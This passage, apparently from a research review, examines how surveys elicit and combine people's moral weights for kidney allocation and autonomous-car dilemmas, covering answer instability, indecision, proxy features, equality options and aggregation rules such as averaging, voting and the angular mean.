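Noise is clearly part of the explanation, because most changed answers occur on close calls and the drift over time is small. It is harder to explain why people with stable answers used fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be mental fatigue, in which case an analyst should discount the later answers. It could also be what psychologists call preference construction, where people work out what they want by making choices, which would make the later answers the better ones to use.

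Ordinary tiredness is a somewhat less likely explanation because sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart on average, which gave participants plenty of time to recover. They may still have become bored with the survey as a whole. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers rated more features as important than their choices reflected, and the mismatch was larger for them than for the other groups. This is slight evidence against the idea that they had concluded that only a few considerations matter, since their ratings should then have reflected that conclusion. But people may also rate features as important because they think they ought to care about them.

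Learning and moral change are even harder to separate. Suppose a respondent favours patients with dependants in the first week and patients with more years to gain in the second. The respondent may have held the second view all along and needed practice to recognise it, or may have held the first view sincerely and then dropped it. The choices would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask what the respondent now thinks of the earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues similarly conclude that there is a fundamental limit to what researchers can learn from choices alone, because the choices don't include people's reasons for changing.

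Even a change with a known cause may not last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations with a chatbot that argued about morality shifted how severely participants wanted to punish wrongdoers. Two weeks later, the overall shift had disappeared, although people whose chatbot had argued for stricter standards did want more punishment by then. A survey on the day of the conversation would have recorded weights that many participants held only briefly.

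### Indifference and conflict

Some people change their answers because they never thought either patient had the better claim. They may be indifferent, or torn between strong considerations. Flanigan and Si distinguish these two cases by counting the points on each side before comparing them. Their model works as follows, leaving aside priorities that concern a whole policy.

Let a be the points from features that favour patient A, and b the points from features that favour patient B. The sum a + b shows how much is at stake for the person, and the difference a − b shows how clearly the considerations favour one side. The person also has two thresholds, t and k:

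- If a + b is less than t, the person is indifferent.
- If a + b is at least t, but the size of a − b is less than k × (a + b), the person is conflicted.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the patient with more points.

Suppose Ruth, whose weights are 0.10 on a year of life and 0.30 on a dependant, has thresholds of t = 0.2 and k = 0.25:

| A's advantage | B's advantage | a | b | Sum | Difference | Ruth's state |
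|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more year | None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Indifferent |
| 10 more years | 3 more dependants | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | Conflicted |
| 10 more years | 1 more dependant | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Prefers A |

An ordinary utility model can't distinguish the top two rows. The difference is 0.1 in both, so the probability of choosing A is 0.52. Flanigan and Si show that the ordinary model is the special case in which both thresholds are zero. In that case, people are never undecided, and any inconsistency in their choices is noise.

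A small improvement in one patient's case can end indifference but may not end conflict. In the top row, one extra year for A is enough to end Ruth's indifference, while in the second row A would need five extra years to end her conflict. A survey could therefore tell the two states apart by improving one patient's case step by step and recording when the respondent begins to choose that patient consistently. A set of random pairs rarely includes such a series.

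Letting people decline to choose wouldn't be enough to separate the two. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a study by Tversky and Shafir in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and one by Dhar in which they did so when the options were similarly attractive.

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in the transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, in which each person talked through three choices. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs on at least two of the three choices in 8. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependant and a patient with more years to gain, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." That sounds like conflict, but Flanigan and Si also counted hedging and going back and forth, which may only show that someone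 is thinking carefully before reaching a firm view.

### Letting people flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what people do when they don't have to choose. They gave two groups 15 dilemmas about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 people in the other could also choose to flip a coin, which they did 30% of the time.

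Analysts who assume that undecided people are indifferent could simply discard the coin flips or count each as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduces the forced answers. In the forced group, the more popular patient in each dilemma received 83% of the votes. In the group that could choose a coin flip, that patient received 89% if the coin flips are discarded and 77% if they are split evenly. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the forced answers that would have been coin flips must have gone to the more popular patient. Many of these people apparently leaned towards one patient but didn't think the leaning should decide who got the kidney.

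The clearest example involves two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When they could flip a coin, most did. A utility model fitted to the forced choices would put a large weight on alcohol. If 95% of choices favoured the lighter drinker, for instance, the model would have to assign about 3 points to a single weekly drink. The defence of the logistic rule doesn't help here, because the rule predicts that undecided people will answer inconsistently. These people would give the same answer almost every time, so their weights would look highly stable in a repeated survey.

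McElfresh and colleagues also compared several theories of when people flip the coin. They fitted each one to 20 answers per person and tested it on another 20. The theory that people flip when the two patients' scores are close was best for 29 of the 106 people who flipped at least once, and the theory that they flip when both scores are high was best for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, was best for 30, and the ordinary logistic model was best for 5. A theory of conflict, in which people flip unless one patient is better on every feature, was best for nobody.

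This is evidence against that theory of conflict, but not against the one in Flanigan and Si's model. Flanigan and Si describe theirs as a hybrid of the two theories that did best, since it requires strong claims on both sides and little difference between them. The evidence for any of these theories is limited, because 20 answers can't distinguish similar theories very well. For 11 people, the best theory was an odd one in which they flip the coin when one patient is much better than the other.

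People who choose the coin also aren't always undecided. McElfresh and colleagues note that some may think a coin toss is the fair way to choose between two patients who both need a kidney, and others may want to avoid responsibility. A model that treats choosing the coin as a sign of close scores would misrepresent someone who firmly believes in equal chances. Researchers can't avoid such questions by using language models as respondents, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that these models express indecision far less often than people do.

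### How forced choices distort the weights

How much damage forced choices do depends on how people choose when they are undecided. Flanigan and Si studied this with simulated people, whose true weights are known. Each of 40 simulated people had random weights on five features, and an algorithm selected questions to learn the weights. The algorithm assumed the ordinary logistic rule. The simulated people followed that rule when they had a clear preference, but when they were indifferent or conflicted they did one of three things:

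| When undecided, the person | Utility lost on average | Utility lost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the utility at stake when the estimated weights are used to make the decision. They are small on average, but the estimated weights were quite wrong, with a total error of 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. When people followed their most important feature, the algorithm overestimated that feature's weight by 0.13 on average, out of a total of 1. When they favoured candidates like themselves, the estimates usually shifted towards their own characteristics. When they tossed a coin, the error increased but the estimates did not shift in either of these directions.

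Forced choices may therefore be good enough for an analyst who needs a rule that usually picks the right patient. They are less suitable for reporting exchange rates or for decisions where a rare but serious mistake would be unacceptable.

In a second set of simulations, people could say that they were undecided, which helped the algorithm learn much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights was below 0.05 after only about 25 questions and 0.014 after 100, on a scale that goes up to 2. With forced choices, the error after 100 questions was 0.16, even though these simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the logistic rule assumes. When the algorithm discarded the undecided answers, the error was 0.34, which was worse than with forced choices.

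An undecided answer is informative because it narrows down the weights from both sides. If Ruth chooses A, the analyst learns that A has the higher score, but not by how much. If she says she can't decide, the analyst learns that neither option scores much higher, or that little is at stake. It made almost no difference whether people said which kind of indecision they felt. The algorithm also did nearly as well when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. Forced choices worked better only when indecision was extremely common.

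The gains would probably be smaller in real surveys. The simulated people reported indifference without error, so a single such answer ruled out many possible weights with certainty. Flanigan and Si also warn that real people may say they are undecided to save effort, and that the gains may be smaller if an algorithm doesn't select the questions. A study with real respondents couldn't measure the error in the estimated weights directly, because nobody knows the true ones. It would have to compare how well each method predicts respondents' later choices, including when they decline to choose.

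## Whether choosing the features is itself a moral decision

The simulated people who reported their indecision cared about exactly five features, and the algorithm knew which five. Researchers who survey real people have to decide on the list themselves. The argument that this is a moral decision goes like this:

1. A model can give weight only to properties that the analyst has coded.
2. The analyst decides which properties to code, how to group them and which answers to allow before any respondent makes a choice.
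3. Respondents who think a property shouldn't count can at best give it a weight of zero, and a forced choice may prevent even that.
4. The analyst's moral views therefore shape the result.

### Properties the respondent has to guess

A model can't weigh a property that nobody has coded, but omitting one is often harmless. If the missing property is unrelated to the coded ones, leaving it out mostly adds noise. Analysts can also find some missing features from a model's prediction errors, as Agrawal and colleagues did. But their neural network could only recombine facts already in the dilemmas, so this method can't find a property that the survey never showed.

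A worse problem arises when respondents guess a missing property from one they can see. Suppose Nadia cares only about the years of life a patient would gain, and gives each year 0.1 points. The survey shows patients' ages but not the years they would gain. Nadia assumes a patient who is ten years older would gain five fewer years, so she takes 0.5 points off that patient's score. An analyst who fits a model to her choices will find a weight of −0.05 per year of age, although Nadia doesn't care about age itself.

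In general, the analyst's estimate combines a value with a belief:

estimated weight on age = own weight on age + weight on years gained × expected change in years gained per year of age

For Nadia, this is 0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. Age is a proxy here, meaning a visible feature that stands in for a hidden one. Other people who also give 0.1 points to a year gained could have quite different views about age:

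| Respondent | Own weight on age | Expected change in years gained per year of age | Estimated weight on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Same values, different belief | 0 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Favours the young for their own sake | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Thinks the old deserve some priority | +0.02 | −0.5 | −0.03 |

The survey can't distinguish Nadia from someone who favours the young for their own sake. The person in the bottom row also seems to favour the young, but thinks the older patient should get the kidney when other things are equal.

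Testing the model on held-out choices won't reveal the error, because Nadia treats every pair in the survey just as someone with a weight of −0.05 on age would. The error matters once a hospital has better information. Suppose a 40-year-old with another illness would gain 8 years and a healthy 60-year-old would gain 12. The model scores the younger patient 1.0 higher and gives a 0.73 probability that Nadia would choose them. If Nadia knew the real figures, she would put the older patient ahead by 0.4, and the probability of her choosing the younger one would be 0.40.

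The assumption that fails here is that the model has all the information a person explicitly uses to decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) call this "complete information" in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated people who used more features than the learning algorithm was given. The more features they hid, the less accurately the algorithm predicted choices, and the less it gained from selecting its questions instead of asking random ones. Those simulated people knew the hidden values, so low accuracy revealed the problem. Nadia, however, guesses the hidden value from age, so the model's accuracy stays high.

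If the analyst showed both age and years gained and varied them independently, Nadia's estimated weight on age would fall to about zero. But the analyst would first have to know that she was thinking about years gained.

### What the same feature means to different people

The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues show that people do make inferences like Nadia's. Keswani and colleagues recruited twenty members of the American public between January and July 2024 through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each participant imagined serving as a community member on a hospital committee designing new rules for allocating kidneys. Before showing them any patients, the interviewers asked which features the rules should and should not consider. They then asked about other features from a prepared list.

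Almost everyone mentioned age early and without prompting. Eight participants used it as a proxy for life expectancy. Some also thought older patients were more likely to have complications. Five worried about discriminating by age, and two of those five suggested giving lower priority only to patients who were much older than the others.

Participants disagreed both about whether other features should count and about what they stood for:

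| Feature | What it meant to those who would count it | Why others would not count it, or only with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants | The kidney helps more people, and children may avoid foster care | It is not a medical matter, and it is unfair to people without children |
| Past drinking or smoking | A sign of how the patient will look after the kidney, or a reason to hold them responsible for their illness | It is in the past, and what matters is whether they have had treatment |
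| Obesity | A risk in surgery, or a sign of irresponsibility | It may come from poverty, genes or another illness |
| Serious crimes | Past misconduct | It is not a medical matter, and it could make existing social biases worse |
| Working hours | Quality of life after the transplant, or future contributions to society | It ties kidneys to productivity |

Most participants thought time on the waiting list was important, but for different reasons. Some saw it as a sign of urgency and some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered. Others thought it was fair for whoever had waited longest to come first. Two people could give the same weight to a year of waiting, one because of urgency and the other because of fairness. If the hospital began to measure urgency directly, the first person's weight on waiting should drop to about zero, while the second person's should stay the same. Their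 answers to the original survey wouldn't show which reason each person had.

The researchers' briefing also affected how participants interpreted waiting time. The researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants then treated waiting time as important only when it was in that range.

Participants also filled in details that the patient profiles left out. The profiles gave the number of dependants but not their ages. The participant who said they wouldn't sleep well after one decision had imagined a child, and reasoned that ten more years would let the patient see that child become a young adult. This participant and three others said they needed more information. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who make different assumptions on different occasions will give inconsistent answers. In a repeated survey, their preferences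 would look unstable even if their values hadn't changed.

Twenty interviews are enough to show that one column of data can stand for several moral considerations, but not how common each interpretation is among the public. Almost all participants volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not affect who gets a kidney.

### How grouping changes the answer

Someone has to choose the features before a survey begins, so it isn't much of an objection by itself that analysts do. They can base the list on evidence about what people care about. For the pairs of patients in their interviews, Keswani and colleagues chose six features largely from earlier research. They included weekly working hours even though respondents in earlier studies had given them little or no weight, and most of their own participants dismissed them too. So showing people a feature doesn't force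 them to care about it. But when analysts rely on earlier research, a consideration missing from the first few studies can easily stay missing.

Grouping is harder to defend as mere preparation. The Moral Machine's software sorted some characters by what its designers called "social value". According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, homeless people and criminals had low social value, ordinary men and women were neutral, and pregnant women, doctors and executives had high value. For fitness, the designers put "large" people at the bottom and athletes at the top. In a footnote, the researchers explain that social value refers to common perceptions of the characters, and that they "do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others".

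For their main results, Awad and colleagues compared only executives with homeless people, to isolate social status. They say that criminals, pregnant women and doctors are not linked to any of the nine comparisons. The change was sensible, as an example shows. Suppose a respondent always saves a pregnant woman over a homeless person, for the sake of the unborn child, and always saves a doctor over a homeless person, because doctors save lives. The same respondent thinks executives and homeless people matter equally, and saves each half of the time. If the three kinds of dilemma are equally common, the same choices give an effect of social value of 0.67 under the wide grouping, which includes all three, and zero under the narrow one.

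The features that Kim and colleagues used also make some views impossible to express. An old man and an old woman both count as "old", and women of all ages count as "female". A respondent who wants to protect old women in particular would seem to care about old people in general, women in general, or both. Kim and colleagues describe "doctor" as "a rare and valuable member in society", but a respondent might have saved the doctor because she could treat the injured at the scene.

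### Refusing to compare people

Respondents who think a car should ignore gender need a way to say so. Bigman and Gray tested whether giving people this option affects their answers. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each feature. About half had to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

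When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two versions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 85.6% of people would save women when forced to choose and treat the sexes equally when allowed to. A utility model fitted to the forced answers would give a woman about 2 points more than a man. Collecting more forced answers would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show that nearly everyone chooses equal treatment when they can.

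In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that users of the Moral Machine could ignore a feature. Every dilemma involved at least two considerations, so a user who objected to judging people by gender could decide on another basis, such as always staying on course. Since the software randomised which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, this user would save women about half of the time, and the effect of gender for that user would be zero. If millions of users had done this, gender would have come last among the nine comparisons. They accept, however, that users had no way to say explicitly that a feature shouldn't count.

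The reply is right about individual users, but ignoring a feature affects the overall result much less than an objection to it should. Suppose 80% of users ignore gender on principle and 20% always save women. The average effect is then 0.20 in favour of women, more than three times the Moral Machine's effect for staying on course. The 80% can only dilute the others' preference. Their answers also look the same as those of people who don't mind whether cars consider gender but never thought about it.

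Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the new option. The first two policies mention killing, while the third speaks only of treating lives equally. They note that the third could just as accurately be described as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. According to Awad and colleagues, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study for half of the questions. The wording therefore matters a good deal, though not enough to overturn the result for gender.

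In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would base its decisions only on the structure of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether it had to swerve. The other would also use personal features such as age and gender. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

The reply also presents unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their thirteen decisions, users could set a slider for each of the nine comparisons to show how important it should be, with the midpoint meaning that both sides should be treated equally. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status. For status, this contradicted the users' earlier choices, which had favoured characters of higher status. For age, the most common position favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman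 and Gray's participants had wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

The sliders probably understate support for equality. Each one started at a rough estimate of the user's preferences, based on the choices the user had just made, so anyone who wanted equality usually had to move it to the midpoint. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but at least one slider was moved by only about a third of them. The pattern was similar among users who moved a given slider, which is some reassurance, but people often leave a slider close to where it started. These users had also chosen to visit the website, while Bigman and Gray tried to make their main samples resemble the two countries' populations.

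Both teams have evidence that many people want equal treatment regardless of gender, fitness or status when given that option. They still disagree about age. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may bring out different parts of preferences that people haven't yet settled.

### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Bigman and Gray asked people about policies, whereas the Moral Machine presents single accidents. This difference may matter as much as the third option, because some moral views aren't about single cases. For instance, someone might want women to receive a fair share of the available kidneys without having a view on whether a particular woman should get one before a particular man.

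Flanigan and Si call such a priority inseparable, because what it recommends in one case depends on what happens in others. They give three main examples:

- **Egalitarianism:** nobody should receive too little in the long run.
- **Proportionality:** each group should receive a certain share of the benefits or harms.
- **Equal treatment:** the rule should decide two cases in the same way if they differ only in something like the gender of otherwise comparable people.

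In their simplest example, a rule has to hand out two equally useful goods, each to one of two people. Call the people Anna and Ben. An egalitarian gives a rule one point if each person gets something and none otherwise:

| First good | Second good | Egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | 0 |
| Anna | Ben | 1 |
| Ben | Anna | 1 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 |

Suppose an analyst asks the egalitarian only who should get the first good. The egalitarian would choose Anna if the second good goes to Ben, and Ben if it goes to Anna. Because the analyst doesn't specify who gets the second good, these two preferences cancel out. The same happens when the analyst asks only about the second good.

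This can badly mislead the analyst if the person also has some other priority. Suppose Anna is the respondent's sister, and the respondent puts 90% of the weight on egalitarianism and 10% on helping family. Egalitarianism gives no guidance on either question, so the respondent leans towards Anna both times. A standard model then puts all the weight on family and recommends giving Anna both goods. By the respondent's actual priorities, giving Anna both goods scores 0.10, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that in such perfectly balanced cases, no number of comparisons can reveal how much weight the person puts on the inseparable priority (here, egalitarianism), even to an analyst who suspects it is there.

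Most inseparable priorities aren't perfectly balanced, so they do affect people's choices, but a standard model may misread the effect. Suppose a respondent thinks that Anna should get 60% of the goods and Ben 40%, and scores a rule by adding up the squared distances from these targets and putting a minus sign in front:

| Who gets the goods | Score |
|---|---|
| Both go to Anna | −0.32 |
| One each | −0.02 |
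| Both go to Ben | −0.72 |

Giving Anna the first good improves the score by 0.70 if the second goes to Ben, and giving Ben the first improves it by 0.30 if the second goes to Anna. A respondent who averages over the two possibilities will favour Anna for each good. A standard model then implies that Anna should get both, although the respondent thinks one each would be much better. Because the model fits the answers perfectly, the analyst cannot detect the error from the data.

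Real respondents may not average in this way. Some probably answer each question as if it were the only case, and others may imagine a typical background. Analysts could tell respondents who received the last ten kidneys and treat that history as a feature. A model could then represent the effect of proportionality on the answers. But analysts would include this feature only if they already suspected that respondents care about shares.

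### Whether the analyst's moral views are to blame

Analysts' choices clearly shape the result. The argument concludes that their moral views do too, but the choices needn't express those views. Designers may copy a list of features from an earlier study, or include a feature because they suspect people are prejudiced about it. The Moral Machine's designers included a comparison by social status while saying that they didn't endorse ranking people that way.

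Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, which would have been worth knowing about even though it wouldn't mean that people want racist cars. Researchers can therefore include a feature in a study of how people judge without morally endorsing it. A badly chosen list of features is an ordinary scientific error, but the choice becomes a moral matter when someone proposes to use the weights to decide who lives.

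No list of features is neutral. The Moral Machine included fitness but not disability, and gender but not race or religion. Its designers chose those features, and respondents could not change them. A kidney exchange that leaves dependants out of its survey has effectively decided that they won't count, whatever its reasons.

A government can also openly decide which features count. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members, including a former constitutional judge, philosophers, a bishop and people from the car industry. For unavoidable accidents, its ninth rule prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under it, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Another rule requires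 cars to accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that the transport ministry adopted the recommendations and prohibited using gender or age in such dilemmas.

The ninth rule would remove age, gender and fitness from the Moral Machine's nine comparisons, and presumably social status too, since it is also a personal feature. A researcher who wants to know what the German public thinks of the rule would still have to ask about those features, but weights for programming a German car shouldn't include them, however strongly respondents feel. The commission's list is as much a moral decision as the Moral Machine's, but the commission published the principles behind its list, so people can dispute them.

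### Letting respondents change the list

Researchers can reduce their influence over the features in several ways, which deal with different problems:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking which features matter before showing any cases | Features that a respondent rejects or that the analyst overlooked | Features that people use without admitting or noticing it |
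| Asking open questions about reasons | Proxies, thresholds and priorities about the whole rule | Reasons that people can't put into words |
| Offering equality or abstention | Comparisons that people reject | Considerations that the survey leaves out |
| Reporting results under several feature sets | Conclusions that depend on how the analyst coded the cases | Properties that respondents never saw |

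Keswani and colleagues used the first remedy in their interviews. A script picked two features that the participant had called relevant and created a pair of patients who differed only in those, with each feature favouring a different patient. A large survey could do the same and never ask people to weigh features they had ruled out. However, people don't always know in advance which features they will use. Four of the twenty participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients.

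Whether an analyst should drop a feature that people reject depends on the model's purpose. The slider data suggest that people may favour those of higher status in their choices while rejecting status as a criterion. The analyst should keep status in a model meant to predict those choices, but has good reason to drop it from one meant to guide policy, since few of these people would want a car to act on a bias they disown.

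Open questions about reasons are the best way to discover proxies, because a respondent like Nadia can say that she was thinking about years of life. But they are expensive. Keswani and colleagues paid each participant at least $20 to consider only three pairs of patients, and two researchers then coded every transcript. The team suggests adding short discussions to ordinary surveys. An analyst still has to decide which answers express the same consideration, and similar judgment is needed if a language model proposes the features.

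Flanigan and Si propose a more systematic version. Respondents would first describe in their own words how a rule should and shouldn't behave. They would then answer comparisons and explain their answers, and the analyst would add any new priorities and reinterpret the earlier choices. The respondents would therefore supply the dimensions of the model. Flanigan and Si haven't tried this procedure with real people, and they acknowledge that turning words into formulas is difficult. For example, "save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule is better the more often it saves the larger group, or that any rule that ever fails to do so is unacceptable. The analyst would also have to ask about whole policies to measure the weight of perfectly balanced priorities, such as egalitarianism in the example of Anna and Ben, because answers about single cases can't reveal it.

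An equality option is much easier to add, and the results for gender suggest that any survey about personal features should have one. Researchers should also test more than one wording. However, the option leaves part of the decision open, because the car will still hit someone and only one patient will get the kidney. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally by ignoring personal features or failing to detect them. Who is hit then depends on something else, such as a rule that the car stays on course. For kidneys, it might depend on time on the waiting list or a lottery. Respondents who choose equality may have strong views about which of these to use, so researchers need to ask them that too.

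Reporting results under several feature sets requires no new respondents. Kim and colleagues did something close to this with their two codings of the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but they compared only how well the codings predicted choices. Two codings can predict equally well and still support different policies, so it would be more informative to report whether the main conclusions hold when the coding changes. For social value in the Moral Machine, that would mean reporting the effect for executives alone next to the effect for everyone in the high group. If a kidney survey showed both age and years gained, the analyst could fit the model with and without years gained. Including years gained would change Nadia's weight on age from −0.05 to about zero. If the survey had shown only age, no feature set the analyst could try would capture what she cares about.

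## Combining many people's weights into one rule

After a kidney exchange has chosen which patient features to consider and estimated each respondent's weights, it still needs a single rule, because only one patient can get each kidney. Respondents with different weights will sometimes favour different patients, so the method of combining the weights determines whose preferences are followed and how often.

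### Averaging, pooling and voting

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, describe three ways to turn individual judgments into a collective decision. An analyst can estimate each person's weights and merge them into one set, usually by averaging, or pool everyone's answers and fit one model. The analyst can also keep the individual models and have each one vote on each new case, which researchers call virtual democracy.

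Suppose 60 people care only about feature X and 40 care only about feature Y. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (0.6, 0.4). Option A is ahead on X by one unit, and option B is ahead on Y by one or two units:

| B's lead on Y | A's points for X | B's points for Y | Winner by average weights | Winner by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | A, 60 to 40 |
| 2 units | 0.6 | 0.8 | B | A, 60 to 40 |

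If the options always differ by one unit on each feature, the majority wins under both methods. When they differ by two units on Y, the majority still wins a vote, but the minority wins under averaging, because averaging takes into account how strongly each person's weights favour an option as well as how many people favour it.

Averaging also gives more influence to people whose weights are larger only because they answer more consistently. If the 40 had a weight of 2 on Y for this reason, the average would be (0.6, 0.8), and B would win even the one-unit case. Normalising the weights before averaging would prevent this.

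Pooled fitting can come close to averaging. If everyone in the example follows the logistic rule, and the survey's options always differ by one unit on both features, with the features sometimes favouring the same option and sometimes different ones, the pooled weights are 0.59 and 0.41. But the result depends on which options the survey compares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a separate score for each option, pooled fitting ranks options by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers an option to a random rival.

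This ranking can go against the majority. In the earlier example, 40% of people put patients with jobs first, and 60% put survival first and favour the patient without a job when survival is equal. Among patients who would live long, one with a job wins 67.5% of contests and one without a job wins 62.5%. A pooled model therefore ranks the patient with a job higher, although 60% of people prefer the other. If the survey had compared only patients with equal survival, the pooled model would have matched the majority's preference.

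### A model for every Moral Machine voter

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues combined individual models with voting. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users and proceeded in four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a utility model with normally distributed noise to each voter's choices.
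3. Average the voters' weights to get one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, treat the summary model as an electorate and apply a voting rule to it.

The third step is there for speed, because a car with failed brakes can't consult a million models.

The fourth step uses a voting rule, and although voting rules often disagree, Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters for their summary model. In their terms, option A "swap-dominates" option B if every ranking with A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. If A swap-dominates B, a voting rule can't select B without also selecting A, provided that the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option worse off because someone ranks it higher. In the summary model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others,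 so every rule of this kind selects it, at least as a joint winner. The car therefore only has to calculate the average scores and choose the option with the highest one.

The guarantee covers only the summary model, which describes an imaginary electorate whose members all have the average weights and differ only by random noise. In the two-unit case above, 58% of that electorate would vote for B, although 60 of the 100 real people favour A.

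To see how much this matters, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with a Borda vote of the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. So averaging lost little in this dataset, assuming the individual models were correct. But each model had 23 features, and each voter had given only about 14 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few for accurate models, and point to the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues as a way to ease the problem.

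### How often a minority gets its way

Disagreement was probably mild in most of those test cases. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies what averaging does when two groups disagree more sharply. It treats each set of weights as an arrow of length one. An angle of 0° between two arrows means identical priorities, 90° means priorities with nothing in common (such as caring only about X and caring only about Y), and 180° means opposite views. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two people disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°.

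When everyone reports their weights honestly, this geometry gives the share of disputed cases that the minority wins:

| Angle between the groups | Minority of 40% | Minority of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 26% | 6% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

When the analyst adds people's weight vectors together, opposing vectors largely cancel, and the sum points in the majority's direction. A minority therefore always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the disagreement does.

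The minority does even worse if people misreport their weights strategically. In the example with X and Y, the 60 could pretend to count Y against an option and report weights of about (0.75, −0.67). The average would be about (0.45, 0), so Y would have no influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute when the two sides' strategies reach a stable outcome. They also prove that no stable outcome exists when the groups are close in size and nearly opposite in their views. In their model, people report weights directly. Shifting the average by answering random dilemmas would be harder, but an organised group could try.

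Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and using their weights also gives no one a reason to lie, and it is proportional, since a minority of 40% has a 40% chance of setting the rule. Critics object that such lotteries leave too much to chance and ignore everyone who isn't drawn, which is a serious drawback when the rule decides who lives.

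Baharav and colleagues recommend the "angular mean", the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's arrows. With two groups, the angular mean lies between the groups' arrows at a point set by the groups' sizes, so a 40% minority gets its preferred option in 40% of the cases where the groups disagree. In the example with X and Y, the weights become 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.60 and 0.40, so option B wins once its lead on Y is about 1.4 times A's lead on X, instead of 1.5 times.

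With more groups, the guarantee is weaker. Baharav and colleagues call a rule proportional if, in the long run, it agrees with each group on a share of all pairs at least as large as the group's share of the population. This count includes pairs that nobody disputes. People who care only about X and people who care only about Y already agree on half of all pairs, so a rule that ignored Y would still agree with a 40% minority who care only about Y on 50% of pairs, more than the 40% required. The requirement constrains the rule only when people strongly oppose each other.

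Their proof that the angular mean always meets this requirement also assumes that cases are spread equally in all directions. Whether they are depends on the units, because measuring life in months instead of years changes the angles. Baharav and colleagues suggest expressing features as percentiles to put them on equal scales. But independent percentiles fill a cube rather than a ball, so cases would still be spread unequally across directions and the proof wouldn't strictly apply. In their experiments, the angular mean was also proportional under other distributions.

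They tested five methods on the weights of the 404 people whose kidney choices Keswani and colleagues had collected over several sessions. Each person counted as a separate group, entitled to agree with the method's ranking on 1/404 of pairs, or about 0.25%. A method's score is the share of pairs on which the worst-served person agreed with its ranking, divided by 1/404. With the original eight features, all five methods scored between 132 and 135, so the worst-served person agreed with the ranking on about a third of pairs. The ordinary average and the angular mean were about 1° apart.

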